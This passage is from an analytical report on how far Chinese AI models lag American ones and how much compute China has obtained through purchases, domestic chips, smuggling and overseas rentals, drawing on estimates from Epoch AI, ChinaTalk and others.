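All these lags run from release dates, but a company may have a model for months before the public does. Anthropic's staff could use at least some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company gave a limited group of partners access on 7 April, and in June it publicly launched Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated Epoch score. When a Chinese model reaches that level, its lag will be two months longer counted from April than from June, and about three and a half months longer counted from February.

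Chinese companies may hold models back too, but scaling01 argues that American companies test theirs more thoroughly for safety, which would make the true lag perhaps a month longer. Epoch AI also lists unreleased models among the reasons its estimate may be too low. To study how a compute shortage affects progress, it would be better to compare when labs finished their models than when they released them, but outsiders seldom know the finish dates.

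### The gap through 2026

At the end of 2025, Chinese models were still clearly behind on long practical tasks. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, did worse than two older US models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, at software engineering and hacking, but was close to them in scientific knowledge.

The next few releases narrowed the lag. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That put it six months behind, compared with eight for V4. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that runs its own tests, found a similar change in cybersecurity. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and V4 perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. These results are especially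 credible because the institute has no part in American export policy.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, seemed to have almost closed the gap. It scored 57 on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

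The cyber tests a week later produced very different results. ExploitBench gives models a known weakness in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and they must build the most powerful attack they can. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that K3 achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that can run any code the attacker likes, on none of the 41 weaknesses, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20.

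In a second test, K3 had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so in six and seven of theirs. The testers switched off the safety filters around the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public versions, which keep those filters, are therefore less useful to an attacker than these figures suggest.

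Fedasiuk and the cyber testers both had good evidence. K3 was close to the frontier in coding and office work, where Moonshot had concentrated its published tests, but far behind in cyber, which those tests left out. An average over all fields, such as the estimated Epoch score, puts K3 about five months behind.

The table follows the Artificial Analysis index from then on. The top open-weight models are all Chinese.

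| Date | Top American model | Top open-weight model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| September (version 4.3) | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 44 | 9 |
| Late October (version 5) | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| Mid-November (version 5) | Claude Fable 5.2: above 62 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 to 47 | At least 15 |

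The gap column does not show a simple trend, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests three times between July and the end of October. On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, which scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the version of the index then in use (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, on which K3.1 Pro scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra. The new version widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from three points to 12, although the models had not changed.

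The gap widened in version 5 of the index, in which tests with private questions or withheld answers make up a majority (60%) for the first time. This suggests Chinese models had benefited from familiarity with public tests. But the firm also added harder coding and science tasks in that version, so part of the wider gap is probably due to the harder tasks.

The move to version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index hurt some Chinese models' standing much more than others'. GLM-5.3 had tied with Kimi K3 in September, according to the newsletter The Code, but it scored only 32 on version 5, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, was well ahead of the other Chinese developers of open models on the new version. DeepSeek's model still scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 28% against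 25.7%, on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test within the index.

The tests stayed the same between October and November, and the gap widened because American companies released better models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62, and only Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). K3.1 Pro was still at 46 to 47 in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

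The same article also gives a lag that seems much smaller. On the Progress Index, a separate scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, K3.1 Pro reached the level of an unnamed American model within 93 days. If American models improved quickly in those months, a Chinese model can be about three months behind and still score at least 15 points below the top.

Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months.

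### How the same lag can mean a wider gap

A car that is one minute behind another is half a mile behind at 30 miles per hour and a full mile behind at 60. In the same way, the gap in ability depends on the lag and on the speed of progress:

gap in points = lag in years × points gained per year

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason. It also finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lag amounts to about eight points, compared with a little over four at the earlier pace. Chinese labs could therefore have stayed exactly seven months behind while the gap in scores almost doubled.

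In Epoch's 2026 figures, the best open-weight models were eight points below the frontier on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, that equals almost seven months, close to the six months Epoch found under its stricter rule.

Even if the lag in months stays constant, the practical gap can widen. Researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to scaling01, time horizons in software engineering have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lag is 1.75 doublings, or a factor of about 3.4. If the leader can handle ten-hour tasks, the follower can handle three-hour tasks. A year later, after three more doublings, the figures are 80 hours and 24. The lag and the ratio are the same, but the difference has grown from seven hours to 56,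 and the leader can now handle tasks that would take a person two working weeks.

The lag in time is a more useful measure of how much a compute shortage slows progress than the gap in ability. A steady lag means Chinese labs are making the same advances a few months later, and as fast as American labs did. A military planner or a customer choosing between today's models would care more about the gap in ability.

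Forecasts of the lag are shaky and vary with the index used. In July, scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On the Epoch scale, the trends never crossed. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on that scale, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Z.ai was gaining 16 and Moonshot 14. If those rates continued, even these two labs, the fastest in China, would fall further behind Anthropic in both points and months.

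## How many AI chips has China bought legally, stockpiled or made itself?

By April 2026, China had lawfully bought American AI chips worth about 460,000 H100e and made roughly 900,000 H100e of its own, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. ChinaTalk added up the chips type by type. Its count of American chips is fairly reliable, but its count of Chinese chips is less so because it uses rated speeds that the chips may not reach in practice. Neither figure includes smuggled or rented chips.

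### American chips

Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD are public companies, so analysts can estimate from their reported revenue how many chips they sold. ChinaTalk took most of its figures from Epoch AI's estimates of those sales, then converted the count for each type of chip into H100e. For example, about 1.5 million H20s at 0.15 H100e each come to 224,000 H100e.

| Chip | Maker | Units bought by China | H100e |
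|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 600 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk is 90% confident that the total lies between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so analysts have to estimate China's share. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, which makes them much easier to count.

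The table's count of 237,500 A800s and H800s is at least plausible, based on a rough check against Nvidia's accounts. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a congressional committee that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023, when both chips were legal. If those chips had brought in all of that money, they would have cost about $38,000 each. The real average was lower, because Nvidia sold other products in China too.

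H20s make up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100e total. Their combined memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving models, equals that of about 1.8 million H100s.

### Stockpiles

The controls apply to sales, so Chinese companies keep whatever they bought before a rule took effect. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, and DeepSeek inherited it. The rule restricting A100 sales was still a year away, so the fund was probably not preparing for it. By ChinaTalk's count, those chips were about 5% of all the A100s that China bought.

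The H800s that companies stockpiled stayed useful for a long time. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, which it released in December 2024, more than a year after the H800 ban.

A stockpile shrinks in importance as other companies build larger clusters. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A fixed stock of chips therefore shrinks relative to the largest site as follows:

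share after t months = starting share × 2^(−t/7)

After three years at that pace, the share falls to about one thirty-fifth of its original size. All the H800s in China would have had slightly more computing power than Colossus 1, the Tennessee data centre that held the record for computing power in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. They would have only about a tenth of the computing power of its successor, Colossus 2.

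Labs stop using the old chips for the largest training runs first, but can still use them for years to serve users, run experiments and train smaller models. Eventually some fail, and the rest use a lot of electricity for the work they do. The A100 also can't do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used to train V3 cheaply. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract worn-out chips, so its total probably overstates how many of the earliest chips still work.

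### Chinese chips with foreign parts

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count of domestic chips.

| Maker | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
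| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

The 90% range runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Some of the uncertainty is about how many chips the companies shipped, but more is about how to convert them to H100e. The 910C, for instance, has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. Measured by rated speed, Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

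But many of these "domestic" chips depended on imports. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo in 2024, in breach of US export controls. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last months of 2024, before US controls on it took effect. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for at most 1.6 million chips, and fewer after manufacturing losses.

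Huawei's output in 2025 is a poor guide to what China can make on its own, because much of it was built from stockpiled parts.

### Why Huawei can't simply make more

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued on a podcast that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. AI work does divide well among many chips, but Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it also makes fewer of them.

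#### Older manufacturing

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Huawei could use larger dies to make up for this, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model with defects scattered at random, the share of dies that work is

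yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has smaller processor dies than the 910C it replaces. Each of its two dies measures about 400 square millimetres, down from about 665. Under the assumptions in Epoch's example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. The smaller dies also hold less circuitry. On paper, the 950 has only about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and is slower than the 910C.

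#### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory now limits China's AI chip production more than processor dies do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to make the dies Huawei needs by the end of 2025. High-bandwidth memory consists of thin memory dies stacked and connected through the silicon, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in volume.

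The memory supply largely determines which chips Huawei can build. Epoch AI expects the company to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Half are 950PRs, a version of the 950 that replaces high-bandwidth memory with a slower kind that CXMT can already make in quantity. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs, which use the last of the stockpiled Samsung memory and some smuggled memory. Only 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and perhaps 80,000 more 950DTs use smuggled memory.

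The 950PR suits reading a long prompt, because the model can process many tokens together, as in training. But the chip's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half an H100's, which seriously slows writing the answer.

Epoch assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling and chips like the 950PR would raise that share, so it is best read as an estimate of what domestic memory alone could support.

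#### Immature software

How much of a chip's rated speed developers can use depends on its software. Epoch cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Developers have spent many years improving CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and far less time on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. DeepSeek ran into this gap when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei engineers, it could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia.

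Huawei's software disadvantage could shrink faster than its manufacturing one. Chinese labs that have to use its Ascend chips will find faults in the software, and Huawei can fix them without a better lithography machine.

### How far Huawei is behind

Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as powerful as the average Huawei chip. Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of its estimates most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6%. Nvidia sells worldwide, so this share doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese labs have relative to American ones.

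Huawei does better at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends in one fast network, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72 chips, though Huawei's links are each less than half as fast. A larger network of weaker chips can be competitive for some work, but Huawei still has to make enough chips to fill it.

A data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates these limits. Huawei owns the chips there, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch's researchers used satellite images to see which buildings were finished and whether their cooling fans were turning. They estimated the number of chips from the cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available at the time.

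Horinger opened its first AI building in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e and reached 81,000 in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The world's largest AI data centre had about that much capacity two years earlier, in August 2024. Another data centre in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may own and use, has more capacity from domestic chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs, about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

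### Do Chinese labs train on Chinese chips?

Chinese AI labs seem to have relied mostly on Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that only two of the 22 notable Chinese models it counted by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that domestic chips have never been the main chips used by leading Chinese developers.

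Developers can train a large model on Ascends. Huawei's researchers reported in May 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% of the chips' peak speed. In January 2026 Z.ai announced that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware. But GLM-Image generates pictures, so its training is weak evidence of how Z.ai trained its leading language models, such as GLM-5.2.

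The food-delivery company Meituan has made a bolder claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether this is technically plausible. The chips should be fast enough. Suppose that the model, like Mistral's Large 4, uses about 50 billion of its parameters for each token, and that Meituan trained it on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the job takes

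6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations

If the accelerators match the Ascend 910B, each can do about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of peak speed, 50,000 of them would finish the run in three weeks. Even at 10%, they would need about nine weeks. The hard part is keeping them synchronized for that long, because a fault in one chip can interrupt the whole run.

Serving models tolerates chip failures better than training does, because an operator can divide users among many small groups of chips and lose only one group when something breaks. Labs have therefore moved to Chinese chips faster for serving. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already serve popular models and are beginning to power training runs.

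DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run its models, according to a Bloomberg report described in Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*. That order would take half of all the 950DTs Huawei can make in 2026, by Epoch's figures. The plan and the failed R2 run together suggest that DeepSeek still prefers Nvidia chips for training, but they don't establish which chips it used for V4.

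### The H200s in Hong Kong

American approval of H200 sales could have greatly increased China's supply of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposed the sales, arguing that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The mainland received only a tiny fraction of that. Only a few companies got any chips, about 10,000 each, although James puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 per company. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

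The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November would equal 600,000 H100e, more than all the American chips in ChinaTalk's tally. But that number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Deliveries were negligible until July, and at around $25,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion of sales that AsiaOne reports for the quarter to 25 October would pay for fewer than 100,000 H200s. Either Nvidia recorded most of the Hong Kong chips under other sales, or the stock there is much smaller than reported.

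## How much computing power do Chinese firms get from smuggled chips and overseas data centres?

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad have roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk estimates that the smuggled chips amount to about 450,000 H100e and the rented ones to about a million, on top of about 1.4 million that China bought lawfully or made itself. The smuggling and rental estimates are far less certain, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies rarely name their Chinese customers.

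### How to estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed estimate. Its median is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered China.

Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips separately at two points: where they leave the lawful supply chain outside China, and where they reach buyers inside China. The two figures should roughly agree, because each smuggled chip has to pass both points.

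#### Chips that left lawful channels

Epoch AI listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips were diverted to China, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine tenths of that computing power.

This total could be too high, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. It could also be too low, because some smuggling never comes to light. The correction for undetected smuggling is a simple division:

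total smuggled = alleged total ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

| Detection rate | Total implied by 282,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million |
| 10% | 2.8 million |

Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of chip smuggling is detected, with a range from 10% to 80% (one of its footnotes gives the top of the range as 60%). It drew on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). These crimes are probably better guides than drug smuggling, because chip deals also leave a paper trail, and investigators who catch one offender can often uncover years of earlier sales.

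Epoch AI's median estimate from these allegations is 530,000. Dividing the alleged total by a 25% detection rate would give 1.1 million, but Epoch AI discounts the allegations first. It assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate, that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Since 25% of 530,000 is about 130,000, Epoch AI in effect counts a little under half of the alleged total.

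Dividing by 25% also assumes that the detected schemes are typical. If a billion-dollar scheme is easier to detect than a small one, the undetected schemes are mostly small, and the division overstates how much smuggling goes undetected.

#### Chips on sale in China

Selling these chips is legal within China, so sellers advertise them and journalists can count the sellers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 a month later.

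Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, a method it took from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's work for CNAS. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each with sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips. The middles of those ranges, measured in ratios, are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

75 sellers × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips a year

Some buyers arrange their own imports without a reseller. Epoch AI guesses that 82% of smuggled chips go through resellers, which raises the estimate from 120,000 chips to about 146,000. The full model gives a higher figure because it accounts for differences between sellers, and a few very large ones pull up the total.

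Such sellers do seem to exist. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the Financial Times reported that a single firm, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025. Washington was blocking sales of the H20 at the time, which gave Chinese companies another reason to buy on the grey market. The market-based estimate through 2025 is 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

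#### Combining the two

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. It then averaged the two results, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities.

The combined median is 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, because both sets of results include some very high values that pull up the averages. Averaging also narrows the range, since an extreme result from one set is usually averaged with an ordinary one from the other.

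That narrowing makes sense only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates share some evidence. Five of the cases involve both diversion and resale, and some of the chips the Financial Times traced in 2025 may also appear in the Supermicro indictment. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

### Why the estimates differ

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
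|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | Based on CNAS | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | None | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | None | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(Medians from a simulation don't add up exactly.)

Much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. For 2025, Epoch AI counts 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power. It assumes about half were Nvidia Blackwell chips such as the B200, which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. For 2024, CNAS assumed about a third were old A100s, so its 136,000 chips equal only 103,000 H100s in computing power. ChinaTalk treated nearly all of that year's chips as H100s or better, and estimated 140,000 H100 equivalents from almost the same number of chips.

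Each estimate falls well within the others' ranges, but that isn't strong confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for the resale market. A single case can also change the estimates noticeably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public.

### Later evidence

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on smugglers being caught. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $17,700 per H100e, the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100e.

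Such gaps can have innocent causes. If servers travel through Hong Kong, for instance, Malaysia may list Hong Kong as the destination while China lists Malaysia as the source. Some of the servers may also belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list, so the 180,000 can't simply be added to its total. Still, a gap this large on one route suggests that the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

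C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These finds confirm that the trade exists but are little help in estimating its size. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low.

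Seizures are just as small. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that customs stopped 72 servers worth about US$13 million in June 2026 (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. Together, the two seizures come to less than 1% of the gap in the trade figures. They are still consistent with a detection rate of 25%, because that rate also includes shipments that investigators learn about long after delivery.

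### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The two cases that dominate Epoch AI's list are still allegations.

In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. According to Fortune (2026), as of May prosecutors had not named Supermicro or any of its other executives in the case, and an internal investigation was under way.

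Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into 141,000 H100e, half the computing power on its list. But the indictment specifically states only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000, equivalent to 111,000 H100s in computing power, as possibly diverted, though they could also have been in storage or awaiting installation.

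Megaspeed denies breaking export rules (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). Singapore's police announced an investigation in October 2025, and the government confirmed a year later that it was continuing (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, 2026). The same article reports that the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

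Megaspeed's case also shows that smuggling and renting can be hard to tell apart. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them remotely, they should be counted as rented compute. That would generally have been legal before November 2026, unless Megaspeed itself was Chinese-owned. C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China but did not confirm this.

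The same problem arises with a smaller group of chips on Epoch AI's list, about 5,600 H100s linked to Li Ming, a Chinese national whom Singapore has charged with fraud and fraudulent trading. Singapore charged a fifth person in the case in November (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Li allegedly helped build a network supplying computing capacity to Chinese customers, but supplying capacity doesn't necessarily mean that the chips went to China.

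### Chips rented abroad

Renting computing power overseas left even less evidence than smuggling because it was mostly legal. There were few prosecutions to count, and cloud companies had no general duty to tell the US government who their customers were.

ChinaTalk estimated rented compute by adding up ranges for individual projects. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk added Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, then multiplied the total to allow for unreported deals. The median estimate is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

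King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead estimated upper and lower limits. Companies bought leading AI chips totalling about 20 million H100 equivalents from 2022 through 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and subtracting other chips that are not for rent leaves nine million. This is the upper limit, which Chinese firms would reach only if they rented every available chip in the world.

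The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from deals that companies or journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. That figure is below ChinaTalk's median but within its range. Since both estimates rely on press reports about many of the same companies, their agreement is again weaker evidence than it seems.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. That is about 37,500 H100e, so it would take 27 such deals to reach ChinaTalk's median. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have often reserved capacity for five to seven years.

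Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Nvidia can't sell those chips to China, so the traces suggest that the developers got around the export controls. But the traces would presumably be the same whether the developers used chips smuggled into China or rented them overseas, for example in Johor.

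### Can rented chips train large models?

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use this overseas capacity for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between distant places (latency). If that were right, a million H100e abroad would do little to explain how Chinese labs have kept up.

The objection applies only if a lab tries to split one training run between China and another country. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, so a signal in optical fibre takes around 45 milliseconds to make the round trip. That delay is too long for chips that must exchange results at every step. But if all the chips are in the same data centre in Johor, those exchanges stay on site, and the engineers in Beijing only have to start the run and monitor it.

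Chinese firms can also move their training data abroad without much difficulty. At four bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens take up 120 terabytes, which fits on five large hard drives. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models there on Nvidia chips and planned to bring the models home (Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal). A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up only one terabyte.

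Large Chinese companies seem to train models on overseas chips routinely. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance have mainly used remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. So ChinaTalk's remark is probably wrong about training at a single overseas site.

A commenter on ChinaTalk's article suggested that China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger barrier. Those restrictions would also make it awkward to serve Chinese users from Malaysia, since every conversation would have to leave China. Chips rented abroad may therefore be more useful to Chinese labs for training than for serving customers at home.

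The million H100e is spread across many companies and sites, so not all of it can go into one training run. Smuggled chips are also dispersed, and often arrive in batches of a few hundred. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, so it is unclear how well they work in large clusters.

### China's total

ChinaTalk's four estimates add up to about 2.8 million H100e.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
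|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought lawfully | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

With Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, the total would be about 3.1 million. With either figure, smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the total, so Chinese firms have lost much less compute than the export rules alone would imply.

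About 1.8 million H100e of ChinaTalk's total is physically in China. The same commenter pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's number, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

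#### Working back from demand

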